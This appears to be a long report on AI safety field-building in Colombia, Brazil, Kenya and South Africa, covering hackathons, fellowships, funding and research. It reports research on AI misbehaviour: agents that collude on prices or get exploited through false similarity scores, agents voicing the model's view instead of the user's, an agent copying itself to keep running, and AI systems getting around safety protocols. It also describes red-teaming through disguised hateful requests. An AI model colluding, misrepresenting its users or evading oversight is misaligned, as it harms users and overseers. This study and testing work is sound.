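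The Guardian (2026) reported that ACLED, an organisation that tracks armed conflict, counted one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333. The 2025 totals differ by more than a factor of two, so a list that anyone can check incident by incident is useful. It is less clear that such a list counts as AI safety work, since a drone with a human pilot doesn't need AI. The connection is that Gelves had proposed a track on lethal autonomous weapons, and the groups behind these attacks might later buy drones that choose their own targets. A Colombian congressman who co-wrote a bill on autonomous weapons agreed to come but cancelled.

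The other winner, by Andres Mosquera, was more technical. It builds on *Thought Anchors*, a method that examines the reasoning a model writes out before answering and looks for the few sentences that determine the answer. One way to find them is to replace a sentence, rerun the model many times from that point, and see whether the final answer changes. Another is to stop later steps from drawing on the sentence. Mosquera used the method to find which steps lead a model to a socially biased answer. If bias usually enters at one or two steps, a monitor could watch for those instead of checking only the final answer.

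The two honourable mentions also combined local and general concerns. Helen Penagos and Juan Esteban Leiva studied why models refuse harmful requests less often when they act as agents. Lina Gomez, Brenda Barahona and Ernesto Duarte built a test for bias in transitional justice, the legal process by which a country deals with crimes committed during a conflict. People in Colombia are much more likely to think of that subject than people in London or San Francisco.

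### Was organisers' time the scarce resource?

Gelves concludes that a shortage of time held his group back, not a shortage of talent or money. The weekend drew 179 applicants and cost very little, but he had to fit every email and follow-up meeting around his job. Since June he has held one-to-one conversations, organised a reunion picnic and posted openings every day, but he doubts that a part-time volunteer can keep the participants working.

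He is persuasive about beginners, who were plentiful, but there were few experienced people. The strongest technical mentors joined by video, and technical teams told him they needed more in-person help. He explains that Colombia's best AI safety researchers are few and mostly live abroad. He also hasn't found an experienced co-director.

Other organisers in the region have run into the same shortage of mentors. Carreras con Impacto guides Latin American students towards work on AI, biosecurity and other catastrophic risks (Malagon, 2024), and one of its staff mentored participants in Bogotá online. In late 2024, the planners of a *LATAM Research Fellowship* set out to find five mentors for governance and only two for alignment. At an earlier contest in Chile, most teams chose the hardest technical problems and quickly got stuck. The organisers knew few experienced people in the country,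 so they relied on mentors abroad. BAISH has tried to make experienced people easier to find through LANAIS, a regional network with a directory of experts. Sixty people attended its online launch, according to BAISH's *LANAIS Launch Event*.

Money was also short, in ways that the cost per head doesn't show. Gelves had no computing credits to offer, so participants paid for their own, and they used their phones' data when the internet failed. More importantly, volunteers with full-time jobs lack time because nobody pays them to organise, so his solution is a salary.

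BAISH says it lacks seniority and time. It has 16 volunteers, and it says the terms of its earlier grants let it cover daily expenses but not salaries. Its directors have been paying a part-time operations lead and some community managers with their own donations. BAISH asked for $27,000 to employ one and a half people for six months, or $45,000 for two and a half. It also lists a $27,000 grant from grantmaking.ai, which would cover the smaller plan if the terms allow it. Even with funding, BAISH thinks the most likely cause of failure would be not finding the right person.

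The Mexican sites partly test whether more organising time would be enough. Six organisers prepared for three months, and one report reached the top 20%, though another team won a place in Apart's fellowship. The organisers were teaching beginners, so a lower rank isn't a failure, but the results suggest that organisers' time brings people in and keeps them together, while good research depends more on who comes and who advises them. A funder could test this by paying Gelves for a year and counting how many of the 25 people who submitted reports finish another piece of research.

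### Three postures and a Brazilian benchmark

These groups also have to decide what their recruits should work on, and for whom. A Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's AI safety work in 2026 distinguished three approaches, one of which is to fit in by sending Latin American talent to existing labs, fellowships and think tanks in the Global North. BAISH mostly does this, though it would also like to start a governance think tank at home.

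Another approach is to build parallel institutions, on the theory that a country can't shape a technology it doesn't possess. The clearest example is LatamGPT, an open model coordinated from Chile and trained on regional text in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. The researcher found no systematic safety tests of it, which suggests that a country can gain more control over a model without learning much about whether it is safe.

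The researcher prefers to reshape the Northern agenda by adapting its methods to local needs. The name for this approach, *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, comes from the Brazilian modernists of the 1920s. They believed artists should eat European culture and turn it into something Brazilian, rather than copy or reject it.

Critics of the existential-risk agenda would say that it shouldn't be an option, because it takes attention and money from people whom AI already harms. The researcher replies that the two concerns overlap in "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control of their economy and government through many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Latin Americans have long made a similar argument about economic dependency. A reader who had looked at options for young Chileans objected from the other side that the best opportunities to reduce the risk are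 still mostly in the United States, China, Britain and the EU. If so, fitting in does more good, even if it is unsatisfying.

The researcher's main example of reshaping is MiJaBench, a test of whether language models protect some groups of people better than others. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) built it at the Federal University of Goiás in central Brazil and describe it in *Safety Is Not Universal*. Standard safety tests combine results for all hateful requests into one score, so a model could protect one group well and another badly without anybody noticing.

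They started from existing collections of hateful text about 13 groups in English and nine in Portuguese, 16 groups in all. They used texts written for each language instead of translations, because an insult in one country may mean nothing in another. A language model then worked each text into a fictional or professional setting and disguised the request in one of four general ways. This produced 43,961 prompts, which they gave to 14 models to get 615,454 responses. Three other models voted on whether each response was harmful. On a sample of 2,112, the result of the vote matched the judgment of human experts about 90% of the time.

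The share of attacks that a model resisted varied by up to 42% depending on which group the attacks targeted. Qwen-3-32B, one of the larger models, resisted 31% of attacks aimed at Black people, but only 7% and 8% of those aimed at people with mental and physical disabilities, respectively. The smallest model in the same family resisted 2% overall, with almost no difference between groups, so the larger model was safer on average but protected groups less equally.

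The gaps between groups were narrower in Portuguese. In English, models protected Black people 12 percentage points better than average and disabled people eight points worse. In Portuguese, they protected Black people about five points better and disabled people about four points worse. This is not what one would expect from the common claim that safety training fails outside English, but it doesn't refute the claim, because models can protect everybody much less in one language than in another even when the gaps between groups are similar.

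Brito and colleagues also tried a remedy. They trained a small model on examples of good refusals, leaving out every example about Native Americans. Its resistance to attacks on Native Americans still rose from 32% to 73%. So the model had learned something more general than a list of protected groups, and unequal protection may take fairly little effort to reduce. But they didn't test harmless requests, so the model might simply be refusing more of everything.

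Another reason for caution about the gaps is that the hateful texts differed from group to group, although the settings and disguises were the same. If the texts about disabled people were subtler than those about Black people, models would miss more of them even if they treated both groups alike. Running the same sentences with only the group changed would show how much of the gap remains. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

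MiJaBench is a good example of *antropofagia*. It applies adversarial testing, a standard method of Northern laboratories, to Brazilian text and to groups such as Brazil's indigenous peoples. Any developer could use its finding. It also shows that reshaping the agenda can change its subject. Someone who came to AI safety through fear of extinction may not consider work on hate speech, a present harm, part of the same field.

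### No permanent home

The same map shows no Latin American university with a permanent technical AI safety group, meaning one with professors' posts, its own computing power and a continuing research programme. The region has the ability, with good machine learning departments, but the work is recent, with the oldest local efforts dating from 2022, and many of the people senior enough to lead a group have left. National science councils fund AI in general but have no budget lines for safety, and foreign grants tend to pay for short programmes. A scholar can finish six months at AISAR with a good result and have no post in which to continue.

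FAIR, at the University of Buenos Aires, may be a partial exception, depending on how secure its posts and computing power are. The debate paper's lead authors work there, and BAISH describes it as a research organisation for frontier AI safety. The Goiás team is another partial exception, since it has a base, but that base is at a centre for immersive technologies. Its money came through a Brazilian science ministry programme, for a project on components of "digital humans". The team did safety research on that budget, but its next budget may not allow it.

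Two Brazilian think tanks, CEBRI and ITS Rio, have proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute designed for a country that mostly uses other countries' models. It would test AI systems and advise the government, but it would not regulate. No Latin American government runs a working institute like this, although Brazil announced plans at the 2025 Paris AI summit for one focused on environmental applications. Brazil's main AI bill, which the lower house had not yet voted on when the map appeared, would require developers to report serious incidents and would ban autonomous weapons, but it would not create an institute.

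Such a body could employ people who now have to choose between emigrating and volunteering. It could also keep a benchmark like MiJaBench up to date as new models come out, which a university team has little reason to do once it has published. It wouldn't by itself give Brazil access to models before their release or power over the companies that make them. Having "opportunities" in the name could also cause trouble if, as Araujo would fear, the government spends more of the budget promoting AI than testing it. A law could guard against this by reserving money for evaluation, but the proposal doesn't yet have a legal mandate or a budget.

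## Kenya: the ILINA Program

The ILINA Program in Nairobi has concentrated on research since it began in 2022, whereas the Latin American groups mostly teach beginners and few of them can keep the people who do well. ILINA looks for talented people across Africa, teaches them for about three months, and pays some of them to work on a research project.

Cecil Abungu, who coordinates ILINA, studied law at Strathmore in Nairobi and then at Harvard, and is now a PhD student at Cambridge. He is also affiliated with the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organisation. LawAI's staff page, *Cecil Abungu*, lists his recent subjects as liability for harm from highly capable AI, algorithmic discrimination, and how poorer countries could help govern catastrophic risk.

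### From a seminar to a research project

ILINA (2024) advertised a 12-week seminar for undergraduates, in person in Nairobi or online for people elsewhere in Africa. Its fellows, who were recent graduates, attended the same seminar from June to August. Each then spent at least 20 hours a week until late November on their own project, with a mentor and $3,500. They could choose AI governance, technical alignment, animal welfare or pandemics, so at that point ILINA still covered most of what an EA group covers.

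By 2026 the fellowship had narrowed. *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing on an EA website whose text was written by an AI system, describes a mostly remote programme with governance and technical tracks. Animal welfare is no longer mentioned, and the payment has risen to $5,000. ILINA has also asked donors on Manifund for enough to pay each fellow $12,000, closer to what similar fellowships elsewhere pay. It was $79,950 short of its goal, about the cost of six such stipends and some travel.

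ILINA says its alumni have gone on to GovAI's research fellowship, the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City and a training programme run by Animal Advocacy Africa, but it gives no numbers. Author notes in its papers give a few names. Marie Victoire Iradukunda, a former fellow, was taking a master's degree at Harvard Law School in 2024 and was a policy fellow with the AI safety group there. Michelle Malonza listed the AI Futures Fellowship alongside ILINA in 2023, and was still working with ILINA's partners in 2026. Sienka Dounia was thanked for help in a 2023 paper and was a co-author by 2026.

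These careers are better evidence than a survey because anyone can check them. But they belong to people who got as far as publishing, some of whom may have been staff rather than former fellows. ILINA doesn't seem to have published how many fellows it has had or what the rest went on to do. Araujo's doubt about whether talented people need a local programme also applies here, since someone who can get into Harvard Law School has other options. It is easier to believe that ILINA influenced their choice of subject, because few of the careers open to a Kenyan law student involve reading about misaligned AI.

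### A neighbour without money

One ILINA scholarship would cover the full amount AI Safety East Africa requested on Manifund. Mercy Kyalo and Immaculate Odwera co-founded this volunteer group, which taught introductory courses on technical safety and governance in 2025. Kyalo writes in *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* that more than 150 people applied. The group had enough discussion leaders for 40 participants, who came from Ethiopia, Tanzania, Uganda, Kenya, Rwanda and Sudan, and 22 of them finished. The founders paid the costs themselves.

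AI Safety East Africa asked for $5,000 to help learners complete their projects, hold small workshops and find mentors. It said even $500 would pay for the basic tools and administration that kept the group active. At the end of January 2026, nobody had offered anything. The appeal was due to close on 28 February, and the group doesn't seem to have announced since then whether it received any money. The AISafety.com directory still listed it at the end of March, but a directory can keep listing a group that has stopped meeting.

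On the same platform, ILINA had the advantages of a fiscal sponsor (an established charity that could receive grants for it) and a founder known in the field. One commenter on its appeal wrote that he was "betting on the founder" because he knew Abungu's work. This isn't necessarily favouritism, since donors can read ILINA's papers, while AI Safety East Africa had mainly unfinished projects to show. But those projects were unfinished partly because the group had no money, and a public appeal did not solve that problem.

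A larger budget for ILINA wouldn't replace AI Safety East Africa. ILINA's fellows need a degree and 20 free hours a week, and the 110 or so people AI Safety East Africa turned away had asked for something much more basic.

### Two lists of questions

ILINA publishes lists of topics it would like applicants to work on. In its 2025 list for AI governance, ILINA asked how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk from "highly capable AI", which it defined as AI that can match or exceed people in almost all cognitive tasks. It also asked how those governments and their citizens could push AI development towards safety. Other questions were about using existing law to prevent catastrophes and about the danger of AI-assisted biological attacks. ILINA treated the risk as established and the governments' lack of concern as a problem to solve.

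The later list, for ILINA 5.0, has seven areas, and African AI policymaking comes first. In this area, ILINA wants fellows to advise African policymakers using evidence, including test results and first-hand data on what AI does in African countries. Fellows can also study how poorer countries should adapt EU AI law if they borrow from it, work out how AI could cause harm in the Global South in particular, or test whether models help people manipulate, censor or poison others. The remaining areas are AI agents, protection for whistleblowers, and how existing law would deal with large-scale harm.

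ILINA no longer has a separate heading for the question of how to alarm governments. It now asks what an African government that already wants an AI policy should put in it, which is a more useful question to bring to an official. It expects fellows to gather some of the evidence locally.

ILINA's purpose has changed much less. It still wants policies "aligned with AI safety objectives", and it asks its fellows to look for harms that would not occur without frontier AI, the most advanced systems. The section on whistleblowers includes the question of how the law should treat unlikely but possible catastrophes. A fellow could probably study present harms under the heading of African policymaking, but would have trouble fitting them in elsewhere.

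Some of ILINA's own research combines the two interests. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue that some routes to severe harm in Africa may go untested because Africans are adopting frontier systems that developers and researchers have mostly tested in Western settings. To take an invented example, a faulty system for ordering hospital supplies might cause many deaths in a country without the stockpiles that would limit the disruption elsewhere. Several of the authors also belong to a new AI safety hub at the University of Cape Town.

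At a roundtable that Malonza helped moderate, Chinasa Okolo, another co-author, described how little evidence there is. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Okolo said that searching AI incident databases for "Africa" brings up material on African Americans. A regulator in Nairobi would find very little there about past AI incidents in Kenya.

### Reasons to care

People at ILINA had already tried to answer both of the 2025 questions. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) addresses the first with six reasons and lists human extinction last.

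They began with jobs. Many poorer countries have grown by offering cheap labour, for example in telemarketing and IT services. If AI can do this work, companies may bring it back to rich countries, which would also collect most of the profits. Highly capable AI could also make armed conflicts more destructive, and these are already most common in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. It could help authoritarian governments stay in power, manipulate people who trust technology a lot, and further marginalise local cultures. They added only after these points that nobody yet knows how to make sure the most advanced systems act in line with human values.

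This order suits the audience, judging by Oladimeji's experience with Nigerian officials. But it carries the same risk as his approach, because a government persuaded by the economic reasons might simply get more AI as quickly as it can.

### The levers, and the missing companies

The main work on levers of influence is Abungu, Malonza and Adan's *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023). Nearly all research on governing catastrophic AI risk dealt with the United States, China and Europe. They noted that even Open Philanthropy, then hiring for AI policy, preferred specialists in the US, the EU, Britain and China. They thought India, Singapore and some coalitions of poorer countries could matter more than this focus suggests.

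These countries don't have the companies that build the most advanced models, but Abungu and colleagues argue that much of what those companies need may be located outside their home countries and subject to other countries' laws.

The paper's first example is computing power. India's national programme had built 18 supercomputers, the best of which ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres in the country. The Indian government could require anyone using its machines to report large training runs, and to pause if a model turned out to be both powerful and misaligned. It could also require private owners of computing power to check who their customers were. Where American companies rented space in a data centre, American law would be the main control, according to the paper, but the host country could still inspect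 the building and fine companies that failed to report. India would have these powers only while the training took place there. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Iowa, and a company that disliked India's rules could also train its models in the United States.

The paper discusses Kenya mostly as a source of labour. Developers improve their models partly through human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI hired a firm called Sama to label data, and Sama's Kenyan workers reportedly earned $13 to $16 a day. The paper proposes higher minimum wages, psychological support and heavier taxes on the industry, which would help the workers and also make advanced AI more expensive to build. Since a poor country might not want to drive away employers, the paper suggests that conditions on aid and loans could encourage its government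 to adopt these measures.

The case for treating labellers better is strong, but doing so would hardly slow AI down. Doubling the pay of 1,000 people who earn $16 a day would cost about $4 million a year, and Amazon had just agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. The authors admit that the companies may simply pay. They don't discuss the risk that a company trying to save money might use less human feedback, which helps to make models safer. And if the 2024 paper is right that AI will replace outsourced online work, this approach will become less effective as AI becomes more dangerous.

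Their argument about fine-tuning, or adapting a model that somebody else has trained, answers the objection better. Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model from scratch. When a company publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, a developer in Bengaluru or Nairobi could turn it into something more dangerous. Governments could require such developers to assess the risks, report problems, and get permission before releasing a model if the danger seems severe. These rules would matter even in a country without a frontier company, but they require a competent regulator. The authors concede that most Global South governments have never been good at providing one, but reply that India and Singapore do so when they care enough, as their tax offices show.

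This argument relies heavily on Singapore, which placed third in the international ranking of AI capacity used in the 2023 paper, while Kenya placed 62nd and last. Yet ILINA's 2025 list of questions excluded Singapore from the Global South, along with China and the other "Asian Tigers". For the countries ILINA now includes, except India, the technical levers are weaker than the 2023 paper suggests.

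#### Votes instead of computers

That leaves diplomacy, which requires no computers. Abungu and colleagues give several cases in which poorer countries changed international rules. In 2001, a group led by South Africa won a declaration at the World Trade Organization that governments could let other firms make patented medicines without the patent owner's consent. At the Paris climate talks, India insisted that rich countries should take the lead in cutting emissions, and the final agreement included this principle.

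These were real victories, but in both cases the poorer countries were largely asking for more freedom for themselves. To limit dangerous AI, they would have to get the United States and China to accept restrictions. The paper also acknowledges that governments in the Global South may use their votes to demand looser rules if they come to believe that highly capable AI is essential for development.

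Kenya has since tested the idea on a small scale. In December 2025 it led the UN Environment Assembly to adopt what The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* calls the first global resolution linking AI governance with environmental sustainability. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates objected to parts of it, and the references to AI's use of water and energy were removed. So a country without a frontier AI company can put a subject on the agenda and get a resolution adopted, but it may lose the parts that would cost somebody money. Two of the three objectors also belong to the developing countries' Group of 77, which makes "the Global South" a less reliable coalition than the 2023 paper's idea requires.

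### What the Kenyan state adds

Philip Thigo, President William Ruto's special envoy on technology, represented Kenya when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya was the only African founding member. Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024) lists the others as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

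The network's founders included both safety institutes and other government offices, so a country could take part without a large testing laboratory. They planned to work on AI-generated content, tests of the large general-purpose models that other products are built on, and ways to assess the risks of advanced systems. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* adds that they agreed on principles for these assessments, including that others should be able to reproduce the results. Membership gives Kenyan officials a place in technical discussions that most African governments only hear about afterwards, but it doesn't give them staff who can run the tests.

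According to the International Science Council (2026), Kenya has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019, and foreign grants and multinational companies still pay for most of its AI research. The OECD notes that the national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 calls for ways to manage risk and safety. The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy* reports that, in 2026, an official in the ICT Security Directorate said a draft AI policy was still being validated and had yet to go to public consultation. Liz Orembo, who argues that the global safety agenda overlooks African harms, sits on the technical committee developing the policy. ILINA's fellows will therefore be advising people who already have a different view of what safety should cover.

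Thigo also has a different view. At the roundtable in February 2026, he agreed that some scientists should study rogue AI, but said the existential threats to Africa were the immediate ones to democracy, social harmony and people's control over their own lives. He also objected to systems that take African data while the profits go elsewhere. ILINA had asked how to make governments care about existential risk. Thigo, an official, cared a good deal about it, but he used the term to mean immediate threats.

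The Kenyan government's priorities vary with the occasion. In mid-September Thigo was discussing an AI safety declaration with Australia, Britain and other countries, with a particular focus on protecting children, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*. A few days later, on 21 September, Ruto joined leaders and representatives from 20 countries in calling for stronger international oversight of advanced AI. They said in a statement, quoted in Radio Generation's *Kenya, Anthropic deepen responsible AI collaboration* (2026), that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This is much closer to what ILINA had hoped to hear from a Global South government in 2025.

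ILINA may have helped a little, since its people and Thigo belong to the same small circle, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The leaders' stated reasons were the speed of AI development and recent cases of AI systems getting around safety protocols, and those cases probably persuaded more governments than any paper could.

The same month, Kenya signed an agreement with Anthropic on skills, research, education, health, public services, and AI safety and evaluation. Whitehead (2026) noted in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* that the company had named Kenya in a threat report days before. Thigo said the agreement would help Kenya take part in evaluating and governing the most advanced systems.

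This points to a country's power as a customer, a lever that Abungu and colleagues left out of their main list. Thigo argued at the roundtable that companies want African markets, so governments could demand safety benchmarks and audits before they buy. Kenya doesn't need a supercomputer for that, but it does need officials who understand what they are buying, and Thigo complained that many governments think AI is ChatGPT. ILINA could plausibly train some of those officials. One country's market is also small, so African governments would probably get better terms by bargaining together. Thigo did tell them to stop competing with each other, though he was talking about who builds the best data centres. A government that counts on Anthropic for training and health projects will also find it harder to be a strict customer.

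## South Africa: a research fellowship and a university hub

AI Safety South Africa (AISSA) began as a small group in Cape Town that taught introductory courses. By early 2026 it was running a three-month research programme for ten people from eight countries, with mentors from organisations such as Google DeepMind and MIT. The University of Cape Town (UCT) has opened an AI safety hub with funding from the British and Canadian governments. Some people are involved in both, but the two organisations mean different things by "AI safety".

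### From a local group to a research organisation

The group grew out of effective altruism. UCT's student EA society held an early workshop, which it advertised in *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance*. Those involved included Benjamin Sturgeon, a former machine learning engineer who was studying AI safety on a grant from EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund. He and Leo Hyams later led AI Safety Cape Town. Hyams, its co-founder, sought money from Manifund to pay a course's teaching assistants.

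The group later took the name AI Safety South Africa. It has hosted two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each, and Hyams credits it with helping at least ten people move into AI safety, including an engineer at BlueDot Impact and a MATS fellow. Its public meetings have stayed small. AI Safety Cape Town's *Community Update*, on members' work, and AI Safety South Africa's *Community Update & Lightning Talks* (2025) each drew 15 people. The earlier event was sold out, so the size of the room may have limited attendance.

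AISSA's work changed when Hyams led a team of four that completed four paid tasks for the British government's AI safety institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The institute then gave AISSA $134,000 for research on how to test AI systems. Open Philanthropy had given it less, $117,000 for general support, according to the organisers' 2025 appeal on Manifund. Few groups of this kind have a source of income other than EA donors. The paid work also gives members real research to do, which the volunteers in Bogotá and Buenos Aires have struggled to provide. But a group can get such work only if it already has people who can do it.

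One speaker at the 2025 meeting presented a cheaper way to test whether an AI agent could copy itself and keep running without human help. The topic fits the purpose of AISSA, which Hyams describes on his Manifund profile as an organisation focused on global catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

### The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship

AISSA's largest project so far was a research fellowship that ran from January to April 2026. AISSA organised it with UCT's AI Initiative and Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation formerly known as PIBBSS, and modelled it on the latter's own fellowship. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperative AI, provided money and oversight.

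Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems with partly conflicting goals can reach outcomes that are good for all of them. It matters more as people hand decisions to AI agents, because two agents that each pursue their own user's interest can leave both users worse off than if the agents had worked together.

More than 1,000 people applied to the fellowship in Cape Town, and about one in 100 got a place, whereas SPAR expected to accept about one in twelve. *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, the advertisement on an EA website, offered $3,000 a month, private accommodation, meals on workdays and help with travel. AISAR's scholars in Buenos Aires are paid a fifth as much, for half-time work.

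The organisers put the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow, or $205,000 for ten. Stipends took 46% of the budget, accommodation 10% and travel 5%. Another 9% paid for research managers, who worked with the fellows in Cape Town while most senior mentors had jobs on other continents. Hiring local research managers is one way to fix the shortage of in-person help that Gelves faced in Bogotá. The organisers described Cape Town as cheaper than Britain or the United States, but gave no British or American figures for comparison in their appeal.

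The organisers considered 12 to 15 fellows ideal, but at the time of their funding appeal they had money for only six, which they worried would be too few to form a useful network. UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places. Further donors included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on existential risk.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, Hyams said the fellowship had proved that AISSA could run world-class programmes from Cape Town. More than 80 guests came to the closing event. The papers the fellows have written since are a better way to judge the fellowship.

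#### Do similar models cooperate?

Akash Kundu worked on a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Game theorists normally assume that the players decide independently, so they expect both to defect.

That assumption looks weaker for AI agents, since two of them may run on the same model. If they nearly always make the same choice, then when one cooperates, the other probably will too. Evidential decision theorists think this is a good reason to cooperate, because your choice is evidence about the other player's. Causal decision theorists disagree, because your choice doesn't cause the other player to do anything.

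In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and ran each case ten times. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. When they gave a score, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change happening by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten runs at 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

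The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and hardly ever about the total for both players. So the models that cooperated seem to have done so because they calculated that cooperating would give them a higher payoff, much as an evidential decision theorist would.

Kundu and colleagues used this calculation to define a "similarity equilibrium". Suppose all players use the same strategy and one of them considers changing it. Let *b* be the probability that another player makes the same change. The players are in a similarity equilibrium if, given *b*, none of them can expect to gain by changing. If *b* is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player assumes the others will stay as they are. If *b* is 1, everyone changes together, so in equilibrium the players must already be using the best strategy they could all share.

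In an invented example, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. A cooperator who switches to defecting gets 1 point with probability *b* and 3 points with probability 1 − *b*, for an expected payoff of 3 − 2*b*. This is more than the 2 points from mutual cooperation only if *b* is below one half, so cooperation is stable when *b* is above one half.

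Cooperation is harder in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues prove that with *n* players who all have the same similarity *b* to one another, an equilibrium can fall short of the best shared strategy by at most 1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹ of the range between a player's best and worst payoffs. At a similarity of 95%, this limit is 5% for two players and 37% for ten. In the experiments, too, cooperation became very difficult with more than two players.

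The results were less comfortable when the researchers examined where a similarity score should come from. They calculated scores from the models' answers to existing question sets on subjects such as moral dilemmas and science. It hardly mattered which set they used or whether the score was based on anything, and Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores. When models read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it as very high.

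This is a problem for anyone who wants to use such scores. A dishonest user could tell your agent that the two agents are 95% alike, get it to cooperate, and have their own agent defect. Even honest cooperation isn't always welcome, because two sellers' agents that recognise each other as similar might keep prices high. Preventing collusion between AI systems was one of the fellowship's topics. The samples are small and several of the models were the cheaper versions of their families, so the exact thresholds may not hold. The researchers cite evidence that more capable models lean further towards evidential reasoning, which would make the effect stronger in future models.

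#### Agents that speak for people

Two other fellows, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, built a public website where AI agents debate questions on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join debates while the user is away. The agents propose joint statements and rank them to find the one with the broadest support. Users can correct anything their agent has written.

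*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared opinions that agents wrote from their notes with opinions they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. The opinions from notes were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions from notes began with the same phrase about technical safety governance. The agents may have been giving the model's usual opinion instead of the user's. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. But longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive, which suggests that users can't fix the problem just by telling their agents more.

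Both papers are substantial work for a three-month programme, especially for fellows early in their careers, but the fellows had a lot of help. The paper on similarity has five authors, three of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University. One of those three, Emanuel Tewolde, contributed as much as Kundu. It is hard to tell from the papers how much the fellows could now do alone.

### Whom the fellowship serves

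The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Only two of these eight countries are in Africa, so at least six fellows came from outside the continent, unless the foundation counted someone under two countries.

The organisers' appeal lists a path into AI safety for African talent and an option for researchers from anywhere who face restrictive visa rules. They had never promised a specifically African fellowship. They also hoped to make Cape Town a world centre for the field and to supply AI safety researchers to South African universities, where they saw growing demand.

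These aims compete for places and money. Six fellows from outside Africa cost about $123,000 at $20,500 each, enough to pay the $5,000 stipends of 24 ILINA fellows. An open worldwide competition also favours people who have already had good supervision. The organisers mentioned with some pride that applicants came from Oxford and Stanford. A graduate of a university in Khartoum or Lusaka who has never had a supervisor in the field will find it hard to write an equally promising application.

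Still, an African-only programme might have been worse for the African fellows. The students at Condor's South African camp complained of a lack of contacts, which fellows will make by sharing an office for three months with researchers from other countries. Mentors were probably easier to recruit for a programme open to applicants worldwide. The Cooperative AI Foundation exists to advance a research field, so it may have been unwilling to fund a programme that turned away the strongest applicants because of where they came from.

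The value of easier entry depends on the fellow. A researcher from Sudan benefits under either aim. One from India or China may have had trouble getting to a similar programme in London or Berkeley. It is less clear what problem Cape Town solved for the fellows from the United States and Switzerland, apart from giving them one of the few places in a good programme.

The organisers could do more for African researchers without giving up the mixture. There were more than 1,000 applications, and the organisers said that some African applicants had published at the leading machine learning conferences, so reserving half of the places for people from African universities would probably reduce quality only slightly. Publishing acceptance rates for African and other applicants would show whether such a rule is needed.

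Some of the benefit stays in South Africa whoever the fellows are. Claude Formanek, one of AISSA's research managers and a doctoral student at UCT, co-wrote the Habermolt paper. In March 2026 AISSA and the fellows spent an afternoon with researchers at Stellenbosch University, as the university's Policy Innovation Lab reported. Gray Manicom, who works there, studies how to adapt models to African settings by examining their internal workings. The topics the fellows discussed that day, such as how agents exploit each other, weren't specific to Africa. African researchers needn't study Africa, but this means the fellowship has so far contributed little to another aim in the organisers' appeal, shaping an African research agenda.

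### The African Hub

People at UCT were already working on such an agenda. The university and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation headed by Rachel Adams, launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025, according to UCT News' *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*. Adams leads the hub with Jonathan Shock, the mathematician who directs UCT's AI Initiative and was also part of the fellowship's team. The Global Center later helped found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI.

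The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body, and the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office fund the Hub through AI for Development, their joint programme supporting laboratories at African public universities. The Hub is the twelfth of these laboratories and the first to specialise in policy and governance, according to IDRC's announcement, *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*. The grant runs for several years, but the announcement doesn't give its size. The more than CAD 5 million it mentions is for a separate alliance that will study which AI tools benefit people in poorer countries, not for the Hub.

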